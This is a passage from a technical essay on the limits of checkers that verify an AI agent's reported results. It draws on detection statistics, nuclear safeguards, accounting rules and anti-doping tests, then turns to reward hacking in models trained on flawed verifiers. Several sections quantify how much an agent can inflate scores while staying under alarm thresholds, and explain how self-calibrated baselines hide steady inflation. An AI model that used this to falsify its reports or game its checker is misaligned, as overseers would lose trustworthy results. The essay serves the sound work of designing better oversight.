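In the score example of the previous section, the noise has a standard deviation σ of 1 point, and the honest mismatch can be up to 2 points in either direction. Suppose the checker adds up the residuals of *n* reports. Inflating each report by *f* points raises the sum by *nf*. Independent noise partly cancels, so the standard deviation of its sum is only σ√*n*. The ratio of inflation to noise is therefore *nf*/(σ√*n*) = *f*√*n*/σ, which grows with every report. To remain equally hard to detect, the agent has to reduce *f* in proportion to 1/√*n*, so its total gain *nf* grows only as √*n*.

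A constant mismatch doesn't cancel. If an honest agent's residuals can average *B*, their sum can average *nB*, and the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate has to be

*nB* + 2.33σ√*n*

For 100 reports, the noise in the sum is 10 points. Without mismatch, the threshold is 23 points, so an agent that inflates its scores by 23 points in total has a 50% chance of detection. With an allowance for mismatch of 2 points per report, the threshold is 223. An agent with zero mismatch can then inflate its total by 223 points at the same risk, and one with a mismatch of −2 points per report can inflate it by 423.

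| Reports | Total without mismatch | Per report | Total with a 2-point allowance | Per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 23 | 0.23 | 223 | 2.23 |
| 10,000 | 233 | 0.02 | 20,233 | 2.02 |

All the totals are for a 50% chance of detection, and the agent's own mismatch is zero.

The extra data does help when the checker adds up the residuals. If it instead judged the 100 reports one by one, it could set thresholds that gave an honest agent a 1% chance of any false alarm in the whole series. Without mismatch, an equal inflation on every report could then total 126 points before the chance of at least one alarm reached 50%. With the 2-point allowance, it could total 326. Adding up the residuals lowers both totals by about 103 points. Of the points that remain in the second case, 200 come from the mismatch allowance, and no way of combining the reports removes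 them.

Even a small mismatch eventually becomes the larger part of the threshold as the number of reports grows. The two parts are equal when *n* = (2.33σ/*B*)². For a mismatch of 0.2 points, which would be too small to notice in a single report, they are equal after about 135 reports.

A CUSUM that adds up the residuals themselves, instead of their squares, shows the same effect when reports arrive continually. Anand, Hassan and Sandberg (2025), in *Feasibility of Randomized Detector Tuning for Attack Impact Mitigation*, use Urbina and colleagues' measure to study a detector with one such total for each direction of error. To catch inflated scores, the upward total is enough:

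*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + *r*ₖ − *b*)

If no alarm occurs in *n* reports, their residuals can't add up to more than the threshold plus *nb*. A standard approximation that Anand and colleagues quote, due to Siegmund, gives the threshold for any desired time between false alarms. Here are the results for noise of 1 point, no mismatch, and one false alarm every 10,000 reports on average:

| Bias *b* | Threshold | Largest hidden total, 100 reports | Largest hidden total, 10,000 reports |
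|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8 | 99 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 35 | 1,025 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 57 | 5,007 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 104 | 10,004 |

A low bias limits what a patient agent can gain over thousands of reports, but the high threshold paired with it allows a larger gain over a few reports. The best setting depends on how long the designer expects the falsification to last. With a mismatch of up to 2 points, every bias in the table must be 2 points higher to keep the same false-alarm record. This adds 200 points to each total for 100 reports and 20,000 to each total for 10,000, so no setting keeps the average gain low, even over a long series of reports.

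### Why some differences stay hidden

Huber's *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965) allows for the model being slightly wrong by replacing each of the two distributions in a likelihood ratio test with a neighbourhood of distributions close to it. The test with the best worst-case performance across both neighbourhoods uses a likelihood ratio with upper and lower limits on each observation's contribution, so that one outlier can't decide the result.

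This works only if the neighbourhoods are separate. If they overlap, some distribution is consistent with both honest and falsified reports, and when the data follow that distribution, no test can tell the two apart, however many observations it has. In the score example, honest residuals can have any average from −2 to 2. An inflation of *f* moves that range to between *f* − 2 and *f* + 2, and the ranges overlap until *f* exceeds 4. This is the same 2*B* that limits detection in a single report, but here the limit applies even without noise.

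The neighbourhoods can overlap even without a constant offset. Suppose that, whether or not the agent inflates its scores, up to 5% of residuals come from unusual jobs with an unknown distribution, and the rest have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The neighbourhoods then overlap for any inflation below about 0.13 points. This inflation is small, but it applies to every report, so averaging over more reports doesn't remove it.

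Radio engineers met the same limit when they tried to detect faint transmissions, for example to check whether a frequency is free. A simple receiver measures the average power over many samples. If the power of the background noise is known exactly, the receiver can detect a signal of any strength by averaging enough samples. For weak signals, the required number of samples grows with the inverse square of the signal's strength.

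Tandra and Sahai, in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (2008), showed that when a receiver knows the noise power only approximately, listening longer doesn't help it detect signals below a certain strength. Engineers call this limit on the signal-to-noise ratio an SNR wall. Suppose the true noise power can be up to ρ times higher or lower than its nominal value. In units of the nominal power, the loudest background has power ρ, and the quietest background plus a signal of power *P* has power 1/ρ + *P*. If *P* is less than ρ − 1/ρ, the quietest background with the signal is weaker than the loudest background alone. An uncertainty of one decibel, or about 26%, hides any signal weaker than about 46% of the nominal noise power.

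Changing the statistic can remove one source of uncertainty and leave another. An eigenvalue detector uses correlations in the received signal, so it works without a measurement of the noise's overall power. *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* (Bollig, Disch and colleagues, 2016) proves that one such detector still has a wall, because the correlation of the noise itself is uncertain. More receivers don't necessarily help either. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) derives walls for groups of receivers that pool their decisions or their measurements. For AI checkers, this suggests that a vote among several judge models does little to correct an error they all share.

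Research on hidden communication uses the same mathematics from the sender's side. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2013) studied a sender who hides a message in noise from a listener who knows the noise exactly. Over *n* uses of the channel, the sender can reliably transmit a number of bits proportional to √*n* and remain hard to detect. Attempting substantially more leads to detection or to errors in the message. Lee, Baxley and colleagues (2015), in *Achieving Undetectable Communication*, found that this limit, known as the square-root law, no longer holds when the listener measures power but is unsure of the noise level. The number of hidden bits can then grow in proportion to *n*. The totals of 23 and 223 points differ for the same reason.

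### When averaging does help

Everything above assumes that the mismatch is the same in every report. If it varies independently from task to task and averages zero, it behaves like additional noise. Suppose each such mismatch is equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and 2 points. Its standard deviation is then 1.15 points. Combined with the noise of 1 point, this gives a standard deviation of 1.53 points per report and 15.3 for the sum of 100 reports. The threshold is then about 36 points instead of 223.

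This is a large improvement for a checker that can justify the assumption. The assumption might hold when different people write each task's hidden test set, so that some sets are harder than the agent's own data and others easier. It is less plausible when one team writes all the tests or when the agent has a habit that affects all its work. A checker could subtract the average 20-point gap in OWE-Bench, but if the gap is 15 points for one agent and 25 for another, a 5-point error remains in every report from either agent.

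Even weak dependence between mismatches removes much of the benefit of averaging. If the mismatches in the last example had a correlation of 0.1 between tasks, the threshold for 100 reports would be about 92 points, and over many more reports the hidden total would again grow in proportion to the number of reports. A designer who plans to rely on averaging should therefore measure how much mismatches correlate across tasks, as well as their size on individual tasks.

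The assumption can also fail if the agent chooses which tasks to submit. The mismatches in the submitted work may then not average to zero, even if the mismatches across all tasks do.

### Recalibrating on the checked party's own reports

A constant mismatch can at least be measured. If the checker has 100 reports known to be honest, it can use their average residual as a baseline and subtract it from all later residuals. The baseline comes from a finite sample, so it has its own error, which is the same in every later comparison. For the next 100 reports, the combined noise is 14 points and the threshold is 33, compared with 23 for an exact model and 223 without the correction.

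The baseline sample limits how much new data can help. With 25 honest reports for calibration, the threshold is 52 points for the next 100 reports and about 4,700 for the next 10,000. With an exact model, the threshold for those 10,000 would be 233, and almost all of the difference comes from error in the baseline.

Li and Martínez (2020), in *High-Confidence Attack Detection via Wasserstein-Metric Computations*, build a detector that compares a large stored sample of residuals from normal operation with a short window of recent ones. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the values in one sample would have to move to turn it into the other. The detector's threshold is the sum of two allowances for sampling error, one for the stored sample and one for the recent window. Lengthening the recent window reduces only the second allowance.

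The allowances also shrink more slowly with more data when the detector compares many residuals at once. Under the paper's rates for the simplest version of the distance, halving the error takes roughly four times as much data with one residual, eight times as much with three, and about a thousand times as much with ten.

Li and Martínez assume that the stored sample comes from normal operation. That is reasonable for a machine that engineers test before connecting it to a network, but much less safe when the sample consists of earlier reports by the party under inspection. If an agent inflated each of those reports by 10 points, the baseline contains the same 10 points, and subtracting it from later reports removes the inflation the checker is looking for. The same would happen with 50 points. The comparison can reveal only a change in the agent's behaviour, so an agent that has always inflated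 its scores by the same amount looks normal.

Continual recalibration has this problem even when the first reports are honest. Suppose the checker moves its baseline 5% of the way towards each new residual. If a constant inflation doesn't set off an alarm when it begins, half of it disappears from the adjusted residual within 14 reports and 95% within about 60. An inflation that grows by 0.1 points per report never produces an average adjusted residual above 2 points, although the inflation itself reaches 10 points after 100 reports and keeps growing. The integrator in the previous section's turbofan example absorbed constant errors in the same way.

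A fixed baseline avoids this but gradually becomes a source of mismatch, because engines wear and an agent's honest habits change when its developer updates it. The designer needs new data to correct for honest change, and that data should come from work the checker can independently establish is honest. Leaving flagged reports out of the recalibration isn't enough, because falsifications that raised no alarm would remain in the data.

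### Must the party know the model and the threshold?

All these bounds arguably describe an opponent who knows too much. Urbina and colleagues, like Murguia and Ruths, assume that the opponent has complete knowledge of the model, the detector and its settings. Murguia and Ruths also let the opponent read the honest measurement before replacing it, which makes it possible to cancel out the noise. But an agent that submits a score can't see the noise in a rerun that hasn't happened yet.

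The objection is right that the numbers are upper limits and that a real party would usually achieve less. Urbina and colleagues make this point about falsified commands to pumps and generators. Their simulated opponent could predict how much electricity consumers would use at the next moment, which no real opponent could do. An opponent without that ability would risk detection and would probably act more cautiously.

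A large gain is riskier for an agent that doesn't know its own mismatch. In the example with 100 reports, suppose the agent's constant mismatch is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 2 points. If the agent adds 1 point to every report, the checker flags it about 19% of the time, so about four times out of five it gains 100 points in total undetected. If it adds 2 points to every report, the checker flags it about 44% of the time. An agent that knew its mismatch was −2 could add 4 points to every report with about a 1% chance of being flagged.

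Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli (2022), in *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that an opponent can learn a machine's behaviour from physical principles or by passively observing its inputs and outputs. An agent that receives a verdict on each report also gets information about the threshold. Even if the agent knows nothing about the threshold, training can reinforce whatever happened to pass.

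To reconstruct the CUSUM's running total, an opponent would need every residual since the last reset, which Murguia and Ruths count as a security advantage. But the total affects only the size of the initial jump. The long-run bound depends on *b*, a fixed setting, so keeping the total secret does little against a small, steady falsification.

Anand and colleagues propose switching randomly between two thresholds, which they expect to help even against an opponent who knows both. Their argument depends on the shape of Urbina and colleagues' curve, which rises more slowly as *T*, the mean number of readings between false alarms, grows. With two sensors and a chi-squared detector, the worst-case deviation is proportional to √(2 ln *T*). This square root is 2.15 for *T* = 10 and 3.72 for *T* = 1,000, which average 2.93. For a single threshold with the average *T* of 505, it is 3.53, so mixing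 appears to reduce the damage by 17%.

The result depends on how one averages the false alarms. Anand and colleagues average the times between alarms, but a designer who wants to limit the number of false alarms should average the rates. If the checker draws a threshold at random for every reading, its false-alarm rate is the average of 10% and 0.1%, or about one false alarm in 20 readings. A single threshold with that rate would allow a deviation of only 2.44, which is less than the mixture allows, so random switching makes the worst case larger in this example.

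## What have nuclear accountancy, financial audit and doping control found?

Nuclear inspectors, company auditors and anti-doping agencies have spent decades checking people who may have a reason to exploit the full discrepancy that the checks allow. Nuclear accountancy has a well-developed theory of this problem, because governments wanted to know how much plutonium a country could remove from a civilian plant before anyone noticed.

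### Material unaccounted for

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into weapons. Inspectors from the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, check the plant's stock much as an accountant checks a warehouse. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the calculation:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock that staff find at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 990 kg and then finds 107 kg, its MUF is 3 kg.

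In a store of whole fuel assemblies, staff can count the items, so material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant is mostly in solution, and some of it sticks to pipes and filters. MUF is therefore rarely zero even when nobody has taken anything, and it can be negative. Inspectors combine the uncertainties of all the measurements into a standard deviation for MUF, σ, and use it to judge whether measurement error could explain the MUF.

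With a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 1.645σ, and a loss has to reach 3.29σ before it has a 95% chance of raising an alarm. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes how the IAEA used this reasoning to estimate the smallest loss that accountancy could be expected to detect:

*E* = 3.29 δ*A*

Here *A* is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories, and δ is the relative measurement error. The IAEA expects δ to be 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 0.2% for uranium enrichment.

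The error in kilograms grows with throughput because an instrument that reads 1% low does so for every batch, but the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. The IAEA sets this "significant quantity" at 8 kg for plutonium.

In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the formula to the plant planned at Rokkasho in Japan, designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman reports that Miller's result was 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities, if staff took inventory once a year. This implies a plutonium throughput of about 7.5 tonnes and a σ of 75 kg, which can be used to calculate the chance of an alarm for other losses.

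| Plutonium missing after a year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 50 kg | 16% |
| 123 kg | 50% |
| 246 kg | 95% |

Lyman writes that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kg before inspectors could conclude with 95% certainty that it had happened. This figure slightly overstates the problem, since 123 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) is enough to raise an alarm. But losing enough material for one bomb would hardly change the alarm rate.

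The IAEA's goal was to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month. According to Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of the safeguards system, the agency acknowledged that it couldn't do this at large plants and adopted a looser goal based on the formula above. The agency then dropped the looser goal from its 1991 criteria. Some people described this as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suspects that it hid poor performance. He also points out that the expected error was still 1% in 2001. The 2022 glossary gives the same figure, but according to the glossary these values date from operating experience in the 1970s, so a modern plant may do better.

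### Closing the balance more often

If the error grows with throughput, taking inventory more often makes smaller losses detectable. With a 1% error, the smallest detectable loss is 8 kg after 243 kg of plutonium has passed through, which would take Rokkasho about 12 days. Miller found that weekly inventories could detect the sudden removal of 8 kg. But a full inventory of a large plant requires a shutdown and takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment. Near-real-time accountancy avoids the shutdown by measuring or estimating the stock while the plant runs.

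In *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (1985), Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg calculated how large a loss could be detected at a model plant that handles 10 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes its material balance every five working days. The standard deviation of a single balance is 4 kg, so a loss of about 13 kg within one period has a 95% chance of being detected.

Over 60 balances, or 300 working days, the standard deviation of the total is 154 kg. Random errors alone would make it 6 kg. Almost all the rest comes from the assumption that nobody recalibrates the instruments in that time, so any systematic error repeats in every balance. Recalibrating after every balance would reduce the standard deviation to 21 kg.

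With the 154 kg figure, someone who removes 50 kg in nearly equal amounts takes less than 1 kg per balance. The best available test detects this 9% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Avenhaus and Jaech had worked out in 1981 which test is best against a diverter who chooses the timing. If the inspector knew how the diverter would divide the loss among the periods, a likelihood ratio test would give the best weight for each period's MUF. The inspector doesn't know, so they assumed the division that is hardest to detect. For that division all the weights are equal, so the test adds up the MUFs.

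Each intermediate inventory appears twice in this sum, once as the end of a period and once as the beginning of the next, with opposite signs. It therefore cancels, and the inspector might as well not have taken it. The chance of detecting a total loss *M* is

Φ(*M*/σ − 1.645)

where σ is the standard deviation of the overall balance and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The timing of the loss doesn't appear in the formula, so this chance is guaranteed whatever the diverter does. A test that gave some periods more weight would do better against certain patterns and worse against a diverter who avoided those periods.

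But an inspector who tests only the overall balance must wait until the end of the 300 days. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* concludes that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the quickest. Checking the running total after every balance is a reasonable compromise. In the model plant, it can raise an alarm early, and its worst-case detection rate is never more than 10 percentage points below that of the single final test.

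Frequent balances help much more when a loss begins partway through or comes in bursts. Avenhaus and colleagues tried a second test that subtracts from each MUF the value predicted from the earlier ones, then adds up the remainders. This removes most of the persistent instrument error and makes changes easy to see. Both tests below have a total false-alarm rate of 5%.

| How 50 kg goes missing | Running total | Changes between balances |
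|---|---|---|
| In two blocks of six balances | 6% to 9% | Over 99% |
| Over 40 consecutive balances | 6% to 12% | 96% to over 99% |
| Almost evenly over all 60 balances | 8.5% | 5.3% |

The second test treats a loss that has been steady since the first day as normal, as would a baseline built from the checked party's own reports. It also requires the exact correlations between measurement errors, and Avenhaus and colleagues left open how well it would work if these were wrong. They suggested running both kinds of test together, with a limit on the combined false-alarm rate. Together, the tests detect most of the loss patterns tried, but the guaranteed detection rate for a 50 kg loss stays below 10%.

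### When the operator's figures are false

These calculations assume that the operator reports honest measurements. The IAEA's glossary lists two ways to hide a diversion, and only the second breaks this assumption. In "diversion into MUF", the operator leaves the loss in the books and relies on measurement error to explain it. In "diversion into D", the operator falsifies the records so that the books balance. *D* is the total difference between the operator's and the inspectors' measurements.

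The best statistic for a single period is MUF − *D*, which in effect corrects the operator's balance using the inspectors' measurements. For a sequence of periods, *Verification of the Near Real Time Accountancy Data* (Avenhaus and Leitner, 1983) found that a weighted combination of MUF and *D* detects more. The calculation takes into account that false figures must be consistent with one another, which gives the inspector more chances to detect them. For example, an invented closing inventory is also the next period's opening inventory.

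The diverter's choice between the two methods depends on how the inspector tests for each, so later work treats the whole problem as an inspection game.

### Experience at real plants

The large discrepancies that Lyman describes were mostly attributed to material in places that are hard to measure. At a fuel fabrication plant in Tokaimura, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment from the start of operations in 1988. By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg. The operator's instrument for measuring the plutonium inside the equipment had an uncertainty of around 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA couldn't rule out that 8 kg had gone elsewhere. It asked the operator to cut open the equipment and recover the powder.

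The operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. This removed most of the discrepancy, although a figure just under 10 kg would still exceed a significant quantity.

Japan said in January 2003 that its reprocessing plant in Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the estimated amount in the fuel sent to it. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg of the gap to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman questions how anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

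Lower thresholds would not have helped in either case, because everyone involved could already see a discrepancy and the difficulty was establishing its cause. Avenhaus and colleagues had written in 1985 that inspectors had no generally accepted procedure for following up an alarm. Lyman argues that the IAEA should tolerate more false alarms, which he compares to the inconvenience of airport security. But he also criticizes the agency for leaving anomalies unresolved for years, and a lower threshold would give it more anomalies to resolve.

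A leak at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain was an accidental test of frequent balances. The operator and European inspectors had written in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was "fully operational" there. In 2005 the operator discovered that a broken pipe had released a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The leak had been growing for eight months before the accounting staff noticed an anomaly, and confirming it took another month.

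Lyman argues that this shows the earlier claim was a bluff. The evidence is less clear, because the pipe fed one of the tanks where the plant first measures incoming material. The loss appeared as a difference between estimated shipments and measured receipts, and balances that begin with measured receipts would not necessarily reveal it. Still, the operator said afterwards that its accounting system wasn't designed to track material in anything like real time.

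The IAEA supplements accountancy with containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras. A camera that records someone removing a container is equally useful whether the plant processes one tonne a year or ten, so this method avoids the error that grows with throughput, but it has no σ from which to calculate a detection rate. At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA also has operators submit production data in near real time, then sends inspectors at short notice on random dates, so operators can't adjust the figures to suit a known inspection date.

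Rokkasho's safeguards combined these methods and took more than a decade to develop. Lyman wrote in 2005 that he had seen no report claiming that they could meet the IAEA's detection goals. The system's designers thought the most important factor in their success was open cooperation from the operator and the state. A state diverting plutonium would be unlikely to cooperate in the same way.

### Small misstatements in company accounts

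Auditors can accept an uncorrected error in a company's accounts unless it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. By the 1990s a common rule of thumb treated errors below 5% as immaterial. Under this rule, a company with a profit of $98 million could report the $100 million that analysts expected.

The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99, 1999). It allows auditors to use 5% as a first step but not as the whole test. A smaller misstatement may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations or increases managers' pay. Companies and auditors may not assume that a small misstatement is immaterial if managers made it deliberately to manage earnings. Intent can be strong evidence that managers thought the amount would matter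 to investors, but it doesn't automatically make a misstatement material. An intentional misstatement can break the law on keeping accurate books even if it is immaterial.

The rule removes an excuse for misstatements once an auditor has found them, but it doesn't help the auditor find them. It is also hard to apply to estimates. If a reasonable estimate of unpaid customer debts could range from $8 million to $12 million, a manager can choose the figure that produces the desired profit, and an auditor may have no evidence of why the manager chose it.

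The SEC staff's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) addresses errors that build up over several years, which SAB 99 had left unsettled. In its example, a company overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years. If the company looks only at the effect on this year's profit, it sees an error of $20, but its balance sheet is wrong by $100. The bulletin requires companies to consider both amounts, for much the same reason that a nuclear inspector keeps a running total of MUF.

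It is hard to tell whether SAB 99 reduced deliberate small misstatements. Those that auditors never find aren't counted, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed auditing and the penalties for false accounts soon afterwards.

### Small doses and the biological passport

Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that increases the production of red blood cells, and endurance athletes have used it so that their blood carries more oxygen. Testers use the athlete biological passport to look for its effects in a series of blood samples. Software predicts a normal range for each athlete, starting from the variation in a reference population and adjusting the range with each new result from the athlete. The range has to allow for altitude, dehydration and laboratory error, so a small amount of doping can go undetected.

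In *Current Markers of the Athlete Blood Passport Do Not Flag Microdose EPO Doping* (2011), Ashenden, Gough and colleagues gave ten volunteers small doses of EPO for up to 12 weeks and ran the results through the passport software. The volunteers' total haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, rose by about 10%, comparable to the rise from a transfusion of two bags of blood. The software flagged none of them during the treatment.

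With only ten people, zero detections is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The study also tested only the software, whereas in practice experts review blood profiles and laboratories can look for EPO itself in urine or blood. Even so, a 10% increase is a large benefit for the tolerance to allow.

Part of the difficulty is that the passport relies on haemoglobin concentration, which also depends on the amount of fluid in the blood. Ashenden and colleagues measured the total amount of haemoglobin by having volunteers inhale a little carbon monoxide, but this is awkward to require of athletes in routine tests. Researchers have since proposed other markers, including measures of newly formed red cells, and ways to correct for changes in fluid volume.

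The World Anti-Doping Agency extended the passport to steroids in 2014 and to growth hormone in 2023, but these additions do little to narrow the tolerance for EPO. The blood passport has still led to bans without a positive drug test, so it can detect changes larger or more abrupt than those in the 2011 study.

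## What happens to a model trained on the verdicts of an imperfect checker?

Training a language model on a checker's verdicts makes whatever the checker accepts more frequent. The model doesn't have to choose to exploit the checker's tolerance, as an athlete does when taking doses of EPO small enough to stay within the biological passport's limits. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, the model may still learn to give right ones, only more slowly, or it may learn to give the wrong answers that pass. The outcome depends largely on whether the checker's errors are random or it accepts the same wrong answers every time.

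### Errors that strike at random

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a checker that makes mistakes at random. All correct answers are equally likely to be rejected, and all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. As noted earlier, a correct answer then earns J more reward on average than a wrong one.

Let *p* be the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly. Because training divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, σ, a correct answer's average advantage over a wrong one is J/σ. Rad and colleagues first treat the model as having a single adjustable number *z*, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). An average training step changes *z* in proportion to −*p*(1 − *p*)J/σ. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) reflects the fact that the model learns by comparison, so it needs both right and wrong attempts. A small change in *z* then changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much.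 With η as the learning rate, the result is:

rate of change of *p* = −η (J/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above 0, wrong answers gradually disappear. If J is 0, training has no systematic effect, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. As long as J stays above 0, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final result. As a rule of thumb, Rad and colleagues estimate that a checker with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as much training as an exact one.

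They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, using about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the test suites' verdicts as correct and flipped some at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
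| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction of change agrees with the theory. The shared endpoint remains a prediction, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still 2 to 6 points behind. The collapse in the last row is larger than the formula suggests. A J of −0.1 should change accuracy more slowly than a J of 0.3, yet accuracy fell nearly to zero. Rad and colleagues attribute part of this to the software giving no reward to responses over the length limit, which adds false alarms and lowers J further.

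Misses did more harm than false alarms at the same J, and σ can explain this. When the model is usually wrong, a checker with many false alarms gives few rewards, so σ is small and each reward counts for more. A checker with many misses rewards most responses, so σ is larger. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the formula gives a learning speed of 52% of the exact checker's with 70% false alarms, and 23% with 70% misses. The order reverses near the end of training, but these models were far from that point.

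The claim about the endpoint also depends on Rad and colleagues having turned off a penalty that many developers apply when a model moves far from its starting point. With the penalty on, their equation has a balance point that depends on J, so noise lowers the final accuracy too. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which used such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

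In other experiments in the survey, the effect of checker errors depended on the model. When a checker flipped its verdicts on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the checker flipped its verdicts on 30%, although J was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Wrong answers that pass every time

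A test suite usually gives the same program the same verdict every time. If none of its tests uses an empty list, it always accepts a program that fails only on empty lists. Moya and colleagues study this kind of error by fixing in advance which responses the checker accepts. Each response is correct, an accepted error (wrong but accepted) or rejected.

They assume that the checker never changes and never raises a false alarm, and that training follows gradient flow, meaning the model's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Average reward is then the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an accepted error. The probability of a correct response can fall during training even though average reward cannot.

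Let *q* be the share of accepted errors among all accepted responses. For each group of responses, there is a direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Call these directions *s*_G for correct responses, *s*_H for accepted errors and *s*_N for rejected responses. Moya and colleagues prove that *q* grows exactly when

(*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *q* |*s*_H − *s*_G|² > 0

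The second term, the "hack bias", is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward in proportion to their share, so training pushes harder towards them as they become more common.

The first term is the "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct ones. For example, learning to write programs that handle ordinary inputs turns some rejected programs into correct ones, but it may favour programs that handle only ordinary inputs even more. When leakage is negative, learning to be correct favours correct responses over accepted errors, and this effect can outweigh the bias.

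The simplest case is a model with three possible responses, one of each kind, and a separate parameter for each. The leakage is then −1 and the bias is 2*q*, so accepted errors grow as a share of accepted responses only if they already make up more than half of them. In a real model, responses share parameters and this tipping point can be anywhere. If the leakage were −0.4 with the same bias, the tipping point would be 20%. If the leakage were positive, the share of accepted errors would grow from any starting value.

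Correct responses can become more common even while *q* grows, because training also turns rejected responses into accepted ones. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, reward and correctness both rose when *q* started at 10%. Correctness rose and then fell when *q* started at 30%, and fell throughout when *q* started at 50%.

They found the same decline in Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on a task that involved replacing digits in a sequence. The checker looked only at the last two digits. After training, 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts passed the checker, but only 2.2% were correct. The conditions of this demonstration favoured reward gaming, because the model had already seen many errors that the checker accepts in earlier training, and the prompts made those errors easy to produce.

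### Why a high J doesn't prevent this

The two theories seem to conflict over whether accuracy can fall when the checker raises no false alarms. Moya and colleagues show that it can. By Rad and colleagues' formula it should never fall, because without false alarms J equals 1 minus the miss rate, which can't be negative.

The two theories differ in how the checker's misses are distributed. In the first, every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, so it earns less on average than a correct one. In the second, the checker accepts some wrong answers and rejects the rest. Those it accepts earn exactly as much as correct answers, and its miss rate may be low, but only because it rejects the others.

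The model with three responses shows what follows. Suppose it starts by giving the correct response 5% of the time, the accepted error 10% and the rejected response 85%. The checker misses 10 of every 95 wrong answers, so J is 0.89. Under gradient flow, training then passes through these stages:

| Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors | J on current responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 10% | 0.89 |
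| 35% | 10% | 25% | 0.72 |
| 70% | 13% | 57% | 0.34 |
| 97% | 7% | 90% | 0.03 |
| 99.6% | 3% | 97% | 0.004 |

Correct responses become more common at first, then nearly vanish as reward approaches its maximum. J falls because training removes the wrong answers that the checker can catch and leaves those it can't. If the correct response had started at 10% and the accepted error at 5%, J would have started at 0.94, and training would have ended with almost every response correct. The outcome depends on which of the two accepted responses is more common at the start, even though J starts at nearly the same value in both cases.

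Rad and colleagues' own analysis supports the same conclusion. When several answers are correct, they find that the one most common at the start eventually displaces the others. If a wrong answer always passes, the training algorithm treats it as correct, so it can displace the correct answers in the same way if it starts out most common. Their equation also allows the error rates to change over time, although their experiments kept them fixed.

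*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested persistent errors by using deliberately faulty checkers on arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6% with a checker that wrongly accepted any response containing a certain trigger word, compared with 85.6% with an error-free checker. With a different trigger phrase, accuracy ended at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The loss of accuracy tracked the advantage a trigger gave multiplied by how often the model used it before training.

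False alarms can be systematic too, and models learn to avoid them. When a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese, though those answers could still be correct.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't, in general, detect accepted errors by studying the training run, even with a complete record of the prompts, responses, verdicts, parameters and gradients.

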